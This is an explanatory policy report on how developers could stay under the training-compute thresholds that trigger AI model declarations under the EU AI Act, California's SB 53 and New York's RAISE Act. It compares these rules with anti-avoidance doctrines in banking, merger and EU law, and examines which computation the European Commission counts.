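# How AI Developers Could Avoid the Thresholds That Decide Which Models Must Be Declared

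## Which AI models must be declared, and how training compute is measured

Several laws now require companies that build the largest AI models to declare them to a regulator or the public. The declaration can be a notice to an authority, a filing or a published report. Legislators mostly decide which models count as large by how much arithmetic a developer's computers do to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A developer must declare a model if its training passes a set number of FLOP, called the compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

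Applying a training compute threshold requires deciding which computation counts, on which model, by which company, and up to what point. A developer may be able to arrange or describe its work so that the total falls below the threshold, even though the model is still the kind lawmakers had in mind. This is definitional avoidance, which requires no secrecy and often no false statement. The scope for it depends on how each law is worded.

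### How developers train a large model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters. The developer splits a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs passages through the model, which predicts the next token at each position. This step is called the forward pass. In the backward pass, the computers work backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. They then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeat the process over trillions of tokens.

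Traditionally, most of the computation goes into the pre-training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe this as the foundational run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Post-training comes after it and covers both fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Like pre-training, post-training changes the model's parameters, which requires FLOP.

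During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. From a checkpoint, they can resume after a week's pause, switch to different machines, or train two separate versions of the model. A training run therefore has no natural boundary. Engineers group stretches of computation into runs for convenience, so a law that counts FLOP must define which stretches to count together.

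### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators care about what a model can do, and FLOP are a proxy for that. The European Commission defends the choice on practical grounds. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single figure, since it is typically proportional to their product, and a provider can estimate it fairly easily. Two of the Commission's anonymous examples show why size alone would mislead. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters took more, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

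The other advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but a developer has to reserve its chips well before training begins. The AI Act's recitals rely on this fact to argue that providers can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and gives developers advance notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because the figures are in the developer's own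 logs.

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". For the AI Act's lower tier, which covers "general-purpose" models, it uses an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP combined with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. It took that figure from models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute in its list ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a different value in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not the sort of model the Act should cover. Because a model's capabilities can override the threshold, a system that only transcribes speech stays outside the tier even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP that turns out to be broadly capable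 falls inside it.

For the upper tier, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model trained with less compute.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly trained, general in its output, adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is therefore not a frontier model in California, whatever it can do. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. The fixed cutoff matters to a developer trying to avoid the rules, because in the EU staying just below the threshold only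 removes a presumption, and the model could still be covered.

### Estimating the total

The European Commission lets providers choose their method and describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies what the chips could do by how long and how hard they worked:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they were used in seconds, H is each chip's peak theoretical speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

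In an example, the Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation. On those figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s performs 20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 9.9 × 10^18, FLOP per second. It passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 12 days and the California and New York threshold of 10^26 after about 117.

The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the work that the model requires. In general form this is the number of passes through the model multiplied by the operations in each full pass, forward and backward. For large "dense" models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, the Commission gives an approximation:

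C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the developer reuses it. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass uses about four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the European threshold and would take the cluster above roughly the same twelve days. The formula as written applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those the formula gives too high a figure unless the developer counts only the active parameters.

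These estimates are imprecise. In the hardware formula, N, L and H come from inventories, schedules and specification sheets, but U comes from the developer's own measurements, and the total is proportional to U. If the cluster above ran at 35% instead of 50%, it would need almost 17 days to reach 10^25. The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects the provider to document its assumptions. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10^25.

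Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts the same, whatever its precision. This closes one easy way to report less compute. Chips run faster at lower precision, when they use fewer digits per number, so a developer might want to count each low-precision operation as less than a full one.

Both formulas calculate the compute used in a given process. Which processes the developer has to add together is a legal question, and a more contentious one than the arithmetic. One example is whether the total includes the compute used to generate artificial training data.

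### Who must declare what, and to whom

The figure of 10^26 comes from US federal policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order to make these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. California's legislature also used the figure in SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous.

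California's next attempt, SB 53, kept SB 1047's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, mainly that they publish information. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same threshold as SB 53.

| Law | Threshold | Who declares | What | When | To whom |
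|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | The provider of the model | Notice with the compute estimate and the method behind it | Without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Every frontier developer | Transparency report on the model | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the developer's website |
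| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Frontier AI framework | Review at least yearly; publication of material changes within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
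| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The developer | Disclosure statement | Law in force from 1 January 2027 | A state office |

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Its thresholds and deadlines have to be taken from the Illinois text rather than inferred from California's.

Some of these duties apply to each model and others to the company. A provider with three models above 10^25 must file three European notices, and California's transparency report is also tied to a model. The frontier AI framework and New York's disclosure statement are company duties. In the framework, the developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

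The duties on companies have their own triggers. In AGORA's text of SB 53, a person becomes a frontier developer on starting to train a frontier model, if they have used or intend to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. The $500 million test counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates, so moving the model into a small subsidiary would not avoid it. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. Its framework has to cover only its frontier models, which excludes anything it trains with less than 10^26 operations.

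A hypothetical company with revenue of $2 billion sells a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in both Paris and San Francisco. It must notify the Commission but has no duties in California for that model. A second hypothetical company has revenue of $80 million and sells a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same two cities. It must notify the Commission and publish a transparency report in California, but it does not need a framework or have to send quarterly summaries.

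The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Neither version has to include the amount of compute that went into the model. California therefore does not require developers to tell the state when a model crosses 10^26, and a developer that concludes its model stayed below does not have to explain why to anyone. A frontier model that the company never makes available to outsiders does not need a transparency report, although large developers must still cover internal use in their summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

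### When a developer must notify the Commission

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute, the total that the AI Act counts, before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at the latest, even if training has not started. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider does not have to notify yet, but it must monitor actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify once it becomes clear that the total will exceed 10^25.

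Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run that will start on 1 May. Its notice is due by 15 March, more than six weeks before training begins. If the planned total is instead 8 × 10^24 FLOP, no notice is due at that point. But suppose that in September, after pre-training but before release, the team decides to add a round of reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The expected total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must give notice within two weeks of that decision and cannot wait until the compute used passes 10^25 FLOP.

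The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider reached it, including any approximations. Providers file the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform for submitting documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An estimate below the threshold stays in the developer's files unless the Commission asks about it. Most avoidance that relies on definitions would therefore happen when the developer first estimates the compute and decides what to count.

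A provider whose model has crossed the threshold may submit evidence with its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models). The provider bears the burden of proof, and the heavier duties continue while the European Commission decides. Actual or forecast benchmark results are the natural evidence to submit. Safeguards are unsuitable because, in the Commission's view, a model whose risks the provider has reduced still has those risks. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

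Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anyone who on 2 August 2025 was training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold for later release was expected to notify within two weeks. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act, postponed many other rules but did not change this timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

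### Which version of the guidelines applies

Most of the European detail above comes from guidelines that the Commission published on 18 July 2025, and it is unclear whether the Commission has since replaced them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm bulletin of 30 July 2026, reports that the Commission issued guidelines on general-purpose models on 28 April 2026, and also mentions guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules dated 18 July 2026. A new text on either date could have changed the rules for counting compute.

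Both dates are probably mistakes. The content that Mayer Brown describes, including the 10^23 threshold and the exemption for open-source models, matches the 2025 text, and 18 July 2026 is the original publication date with the wrong year. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. The Swedish version, the European Commission's *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), still showed the same date and list of files on 25 August 2026, after both supposed revisions. A copy of the Commission's general policy page from 28 April describes the 2025 guidelines, so the firm may have mistaken the web page's date for the document's. The July 2025 text remained current until at least late August 2026.

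The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these rules, has also released a set of frequently asked questions, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises. The questions cover compute thresholds and modified models, but they are a separate document, not a revision of the guidelines. In July 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) described the guidelines as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. The Commission's page now offers them in all 24 official languages, so this is no longer a reason to doubt their status.

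The European Commission's current guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires, and it may amend or withdraw them. A revision could change the 10^23 figure and the instructions for counting compute. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, so the Commission could change it only by adopting a delegated act, a binding measure under powers that the legislators gave it.

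## The difference between avoidance, efficiency and concealment

A developer might not file a notice about a model for several reasons. The model may be small, or the developer may have found a way to train a strong model with less compute. The developer may also have misread an unclear rule or lied about how much compute it used. Definitional avoidance refers only to cases where the developer arranged its work to fall outside the rule's wording.

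A developer avoids a declaration rule when it meets three conditions. It arranges or describes its work so that the rule does not apply, on a reading it could defend even if all the facts were disclosed. Its model is still the kind that lawmakers wrote the rule for. And it would have acted differently if the law had contained no threshold.

Avoidance must rest on a reading of the rule that would hold up under full disclosure, so the definition excludes false reporting and concealment. A developer that spends 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on a model must notify the European Commission. If it files nothing and hides its logs, it has broken the rule, even if it never made a false statement. The distinction is harder to draw when the total is an estimate. Suppose the developer measured its chips at 50% of peak speed but enters 40% in the Commission's hardware formula, which lowers the total to 8.8 × 10^24.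 The true figure is 25% above the reported one, within the 30% margin that the Commission allows. But that margin is for a provider's best judgement, and a developer that measures 50% and enters 40% is making a false report.

A real saving of compute differs from avoidance because the developer would have made it even without a threshold. Chips and electricity are expensive, so developers look for better data and training methods whether or not compute is regulated. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that used to take 2 × 10^25, the law may fail to cover a model that it should. That is a weakness of using compute as a proxy, and the developer has not exploited anything. A developer might also choose a cheaper method partly to save money and partly to stay under the threshold. In that case, it helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same choice if the law had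 no threshold.

In an honest dispute, the rule is unclear and the developer adopts a reading it believes is correct. For example, suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 8 × 10^23 to generate artificial training data. If the data generation counts, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 and the developer must notify. Outsiders can look for signs that the developer is sincere, such as whether it wrote down both totals, asked the regulator, and counted the same way for earlier models, when the choice did not affect whether it had to notify. A developer that changes its counting method just as its total nears the threshold would struggle to show that the dispute is honest.

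### A training run that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The cluster of 20,000 H100 chips from the earlier example reaches 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP after about 11 days. Another 14 hours would take it past the EU threshold. If a developer stops training at this point, its logs look the same whatever its reason for stopping.

Suppose the developer stopped because of cost, when its 11-day booking of the cluster ran out. This is not avoidance, because the developer would have stopped there under any law, even though its model may be almost as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP. But another fourteen hours would have added little to the bill, so a developer that gives cost as its reason should be able to produce the booking.

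Now suppose the developer planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and managers cut this to 9.5 × 10^24 after a lawyer pointed out the threshold. If the model still has the capabilities that concerned the legislators, this is about the mildest form of definitional avoidance. If the cut left the model without those capabilities, the threshold has worked and there was no avoidance. The cut is lawful, and no notice is due because the true total is below the threshold. The developer has given up 14% of its planned compute, and the Commission can still designate the model if it proves capable enough.

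The answer changes again if the developer resumes training the next month, adds 10^24 FLOP over 28 hours, and only then releases the model. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, because a pause does not reset the EU's cumulative count. The original plan triggered the duty to notify if it included the second stretch, and the later decision to resume triggered it if the developer really had finished and then changed its mind. To show a gap in the definitions, the developer would need a further argument, for example that the second stretch produced a new model with its own total.

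A plan to resume training matters from the first day in California too, because SB 53 also counts the computing power a developer intends to use.

These developers differ in purpose, and the evidence of this is in their budgets, plans and emails. Other fields of law have dealt with the same problem for decades and disagree about how much weight to give such evidence.

### Cash deposits and company mergers

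US banking law is the strictest about purpose. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime for customers to split up transactions to prevent these reports, even if the money is legal. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the requirements. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

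In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much prosecutors had to prove about a defendant's state of mind. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff told him about the reporting rule and sent him by limousine, with an employee, to nearby banks, where he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. He admitted that he had split up the purchases to avoid the reports.

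The Court still reversed his conviction, by five votes to four. The criminal penalty at the time applied only to people who broke the rule "willfully", and the majority held that the government therefore had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting was illegal. Knowing about the reports and wanting to avoid them was not enough. Justice Ginsburg gave examples of splitting that hardly seem wicked. A shop owner takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit. In an example from an 1873 judgment, a man who owes $20 writes two $10 checks because the Stamp Act taxed checks of $20 and over. The dissenters thought it was enough that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and set out to defeat it. Congress adopted their view within the year by deleting the word "willfully". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, prosecutors have since September 1994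 had to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report.

A developer that trains to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to resume next month is acting much like a customer who deposits $9,500 today and keeps the rest for tomorrow. But the developer could not be charged under this statute, which covers only reports and records about cash and similar instruments. Ratzlaf's case shows why the wording of AI law matters, because his conduct was the same under both versions of the statute and one word determined whether the government had proved a crime.

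American merger law looks first at what happened and then at purpose. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before they complete deals above a certain size. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.90* (2010), the agencies must disregard any device that the parties use to avoid this duty and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. In one of the rule's examples, a chain of twenty hardware stores is worth more than $50 million in total. The seller and the buyer sign five contracts for $12 million each, transferring four stores at a time on five successive days. No contract reaches the threshold, but the agencies treat the five as a single sale.

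The rule also covers more elaborate structures. In 2016 Toshiba was selling its medical business to Canon and needed the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left too little time for merger clearance. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Toshiba sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900 and sold Canon a single non-voting share, plus options, for roughly $6 billion. Neither sale was reportable by itself. The agencies argued that Canon had in substance bought the business at that point, and in 2019 the two companies paid $2.5 million each to settle.

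FTC staff apply the rule by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish for quick cash was legitimate but no defence, because Toshiba could get the cash quickly only if the filing was delayed. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would have been treated differently. The staff also say that a buyer who acquires less than the threshold amount specifically to escape review does not break the rule, because the purchase is below the threshold in substance.

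The law firm HSF Kramer takes the same view of deals that the parties deliberately price just under the line. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) also gives an example about arrangements made in advance. Two companies form a joint venture in which each holds 49% and an outsider holds the other 2%. Nobody controls the venture, so a deal of moderate size requires no filing. The firm considers this lawful if the outsider is there to stay. If the companies have already agreed to take over the 2% later, the agencies could treat the structure as a device for avoiding the filing.

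By this reasoning, the developer that cut its plan to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP did nothing wrong, because it never performed the operations it cut. A developer that always meant to resume is in the same position as the hardware chain. But Rule 801.90 covers only merger filings, so it does not apply to either developer.

### Split projects and artificial arrangements in EU law

The European Court of Justice dealt with project splitting in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). A 1985 directive required member states to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, but let them set thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland required an assessment only above 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for planting forests and 100 for land reclamation. The court found that Ireland had exceeded its discretion because it considered only a project's size and did nothing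 to stop developers from splitting projects to stay below the thresholds.

Ireland objected that the European Commission had not proved actual abuse of the thresholds. The Court answered that proof was unnecessary because the defect was in the wording of the Irish legislation, which could be challenged before any damage occurred.

This judgment would not help a regulator against an AI developer. It binds the state that transposes a directive into national law, whereas the AI Act is a regulation that sets its own threshold. A forester who planted 69 hectares had not broken Irish law, and the Court did not suggest otherwise. The reasoning is still relevant to how lawmakers design thresholds. The judges objected to a test based on size alone. California's fixed cutoff fits that description better than the AI Act's presumption does, although EU law does not bind California.

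The EU principle that nobody may rely on EU law abusively has the best chance of any doctrine of applying to an AI developer without new legislation. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). In 1987 the German company Emsland-Stärke exported starch products to Switzerland and collected export refunds, a subsidy for goods that left the Community. The buyers were two companies at the same address in Lucerne, run by the same people. They sent the goods straight back, unaltered and on the same transport, some to Germany and some to Italy. The round trip was profitable because the refund was generous and import duties were low. German customs demanded about 320,000 marks back, although the exporter had met every formal condition.

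The Court set a two-part test. Objectively, the circumstances must show that the purpose of the rules was not achieved, despite formal compliance. Subjectively, the trader must have intended to gain an advantage from the rules by artificially creating the conditions for it. Collusion between the exporter and the Swiss importer would be evidence of that intention, and the Court left the German judges to decide whether it existed.

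The second leading case is about value added tax (VAT). Halifax, a bank whose business was mostly exempt from the tax, inserted extra companies and transactions between itself and the builder of its call centres so that it could recover VAT on the construction. The European Court of Justice held that an abuse exists if the tax advantage would be contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that gaining it was the essential aim of the transactions. isurv's *Halifax plc v Customs & Excise Commissioners* reports that the authorities then redefine the transactions to restore the situation that would have existed without the abuse.

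For AI, this could mean adding together stretches of training that a developer separated only to stay under the threshold. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP between two subsidiaries, each doing 8 × 10^24, and a gap in the counting rules means the halves are not added together. The model is as capable as if it had been trained in a single run, so the Act's purpose has failed. If the split made no technical or commercial sense, the arrangement also looks artificial. A company that divided the work because no single site had enough chips would have a good defence, since avoiding the threshold was not its essential aim.

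This argument faces obstacles. In both leading cases a business claimed money, and the authorities took the money back or refused it. A developer below the threshold has instead escaped a burden, and a court would have to accept that as the same sort of advantage. In the extract quoted in *Halifax plc etc v Commissioners of Customs and Excise*, the test is worded for "the sphere of VAT". Fines are even harder to justify, because a fine for failing to notify is a penalty. When Emsland-Stärke complained that a general principle was too vague a basis for making it pay, the judges replied that repayment is not a penalty, for which "a clear and unambiguous legal basis" would be necessary. The principle might therefore allow the Commission to treat a model as covered from now on, but not to punish the developer for the months before.

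The test also does not easily catch a developer that actually stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because there is nothing artificial about not performing further operations. The Commission's power of designation is the more direct tool in that case.

### What firms do near a threshold

Court records contain many examples of people who deliberately stayed just below a threshold. Ratzlaf's checks were for $9,500 each, according to the dissent. HSF Kramer recounts that in September and October 1987, the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million worth of shares in the American company Koppers, just under the $15 million merger-filing threshold. At the same time, Beazer formed a partnership with two financial institutions, in which nobody held half, and the partnership kept buying shares without filing. Beazer later obtained the institutions' shares through options agreed in advance. The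 agencies sued over the partnership, which they called a device for avoidance, and Beazer paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992.

The Irish evidence is suggestive but weaker. Ireland did not deny that no peat extraction project had ever gone through an environmental assessment, even though machines had transformed the industry. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites totalling 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares against a threshold of 100. These figures show that the threshold was catching nothing, but not that anyone split a project to stay under it, because small farmers clear small fields anyway. The closest parallel to a training run is peat extraction at Clonfinane bog, which began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares without an assessment. By the time anyone asked in 1996 whether it needed one, the works covered more than 50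 hectares.

Lawsuits reveal only the people the authorities noticed. To find out how common the behaviour is, researchers have to compare the number of cases just below a threshold with the number they would expect if the threshold did not exist. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart studied American acquisitions this way and found an unusual number of deals just under the merger-notification threshold. Such a surplus shows that the threshold affects behaviour, but not whether a buyer settled for a smaller purchase or moved part of the price somewhere else, which is the difference that matters under Rule 801.90.

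A firm may also have no duty to file a deal far above the threshold if a definition excludes it. In December 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired many of its key employees. FTC officials have long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the merger rules, and hiring people is not an acquisition, so the companies did not file. Senators Warren and Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that the structure might be a device for avoidance. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, pointing out that Groq still operates and can license the same technology to others. It concedes that the answer could change if a licensor granted a licence that was non-exclusive in name only and then dissolved itself.

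That deal concerned merger review, so it is not evidence about how anyone counts training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several techniques developers could use to improve a model while keeping its counted compute low, using the example of a hypothetical developer with a "Model A" below the threshold. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued in 2024 that a FLOP threshold gives providers an incentive to get under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". These arguments concern opportunity and motive, and neither documents a case of an AI developer staying under a compute threshold to escape a duty.

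Such a case would be hard to detect from outside, since developers below the line do not have to publish their compute figures. Economists can detect avoidance of merger thresholds by looking for a surplus of deals just below the line, but that method would not work well here. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model above 10^26. Those counts will have grown since, but the method needs far more cases. It also needs precise figures, and a reported total that may be 30% out cannot show whether a developer stopped 5% short. Without a leaked plan, a court case or an inspection of a developer's records, it remains unknown whether any developer has actually avoided a threshold.

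A developer that planned to exceed the threshold by a lot has less incentive to stay below it than one that planned to exceed it by a little, because it would escape the same duties but give up more compute. The table shows how much compute developers with different plans would give up by stopping at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Planned training compute | Share of the plan given up |
|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP | 10% |
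| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 53% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 91% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 98% |

A developer that planned 1.05 × 10^25 loses very little by staying under the threshold. One that planned 5 × 10^26 would have to abandon the model it wanted to build, and the saving on paperwork and risk assessments is unlikely to be worth that. The Commission also allows a 30% margin for estimates, so a developer just over the threshold can be tempted to choose assumptions that bring its estimate below it. At 5 × 10^26, no plausible assumptions would do that.

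The temptation to stay below a threshold should also be greatest for a company about to cross it for the first time. In California, a company with revenue above $500 million that keeps its only large model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations avoids the frontier AI framework and the quarterly risk summaries. A competitor that already has a frontier model must publish a framework anyway, so it would avoid little more than one transparency report by keeping its next model below the threshold.

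Compute-saving techniques may tempt more developers to avoid a threshold, but the savings are limited. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with the help of an existing one can save up to about ten times the compute. If so, a developer whose model would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP could get it down to the EU threshold of 10^25, while one whose model needed 5 × 10^26 would still be at five times the threshold. A definition that excludes a whole category of models is more useful to the largest developers. For example, California's exemption from transparency reports for models that stay inside the company applies at 10^27 operations as well as at 10^26.

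## Disputes over how much compute to count

A developer that wants to stay below 10^25 FLOP without giving up any training has to find computation that the law does not count. The AI Act offers little guidance on what to count. One of its recitals covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In an annex to its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gave examples of compute to include and exclude, and warned that the list of exclusions may change as technology does.

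| Computation | Counted towards 10^25? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters | Yes | Follows from the general rule |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to select the good ones |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | None given |
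| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | Purely diagnostic work does not enhance capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They help only through lessons that humans learn |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | None given |
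| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | None given |
| Recomputing intermediate results during training | No | It only saves memory |

### What a developer could place under each exclusion

The exclusion for public synthetic data makes sense for text that a developer collects from the web, because nobody can tell how much of it came from a model. But the wording also covers data that the developer generated itself, where the exclusion makes less sense because the developer knows exactly how much compute it used. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training and 2 × 10^24 on generating a private dataset. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so it must notify. If it posts the dataset on a public website before training starts, the total falls to 9 × 10^24 under a literal reading.

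This manoeuvre gives competitors the data for free, so a developer might publish the dataset where nobody will find it, or take it down a month later. The Commission does not define "publicly accessible", but a dataset that nobody could realistically use would look like the artificial arrangements that the Court of Justice condemned in the starch export case. If others download and use the dataset, the argument that publishing it was avoidance is much weaker.

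The exclusion for evaluations is harder to abuse because it covers only compute used "purely" for evaluation. A developer could run its model on a million mathematics problems, call this an evaluation, and later train on the correct solutions. Those solutions would then be private synthetic data, and the compute used to generate them would count, including the compute spent on wrong answers. But the logs from the first stage look the same whether or not the developer later trains on the solutions, so an inspector would have to trace what happened to the outputs.

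The exclusion for lessons learned by people is the vaguest. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, yet it excludes failed data experiments whose results the developer discards. A developer that generates ten batches of data at 10^23 FLOP each and keeps only the best can describe the other nine as discarded data, which adds 9 × 10^23 FLOP to the count, or as failed experiments, which adds nothing. The Commission's reasoning favours counting the nine if the developer needed all ten batches to find the best one, and excluding them if they were early attempts with a method that did not work.

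The same problem arises with discarded versions of the model itself. Suppose a developer takes a checkpoint trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, trains three copies of it in different ways using 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, and releases the best. The developer has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the released model's own training adds up to only 7 × 10^24. The annex has no entry for discarded branches. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study that Erben, Negele and other outside experts wrote for the Commission's research service, would leave them out on the grounds that such experiments advance the field in general rather than one model. That reasoning is convincing for a small test of a new technique, but less so for three full candidates trained in order to pick the best, which closely resembles picking ten samples out of 100.

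The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" also implies that a person reads the results and decides what to do next. If software carries out hundreds of trial runs and sets the final training recipe automatically, no human has learned anything from them, so the compute arguably counts under the general rule.

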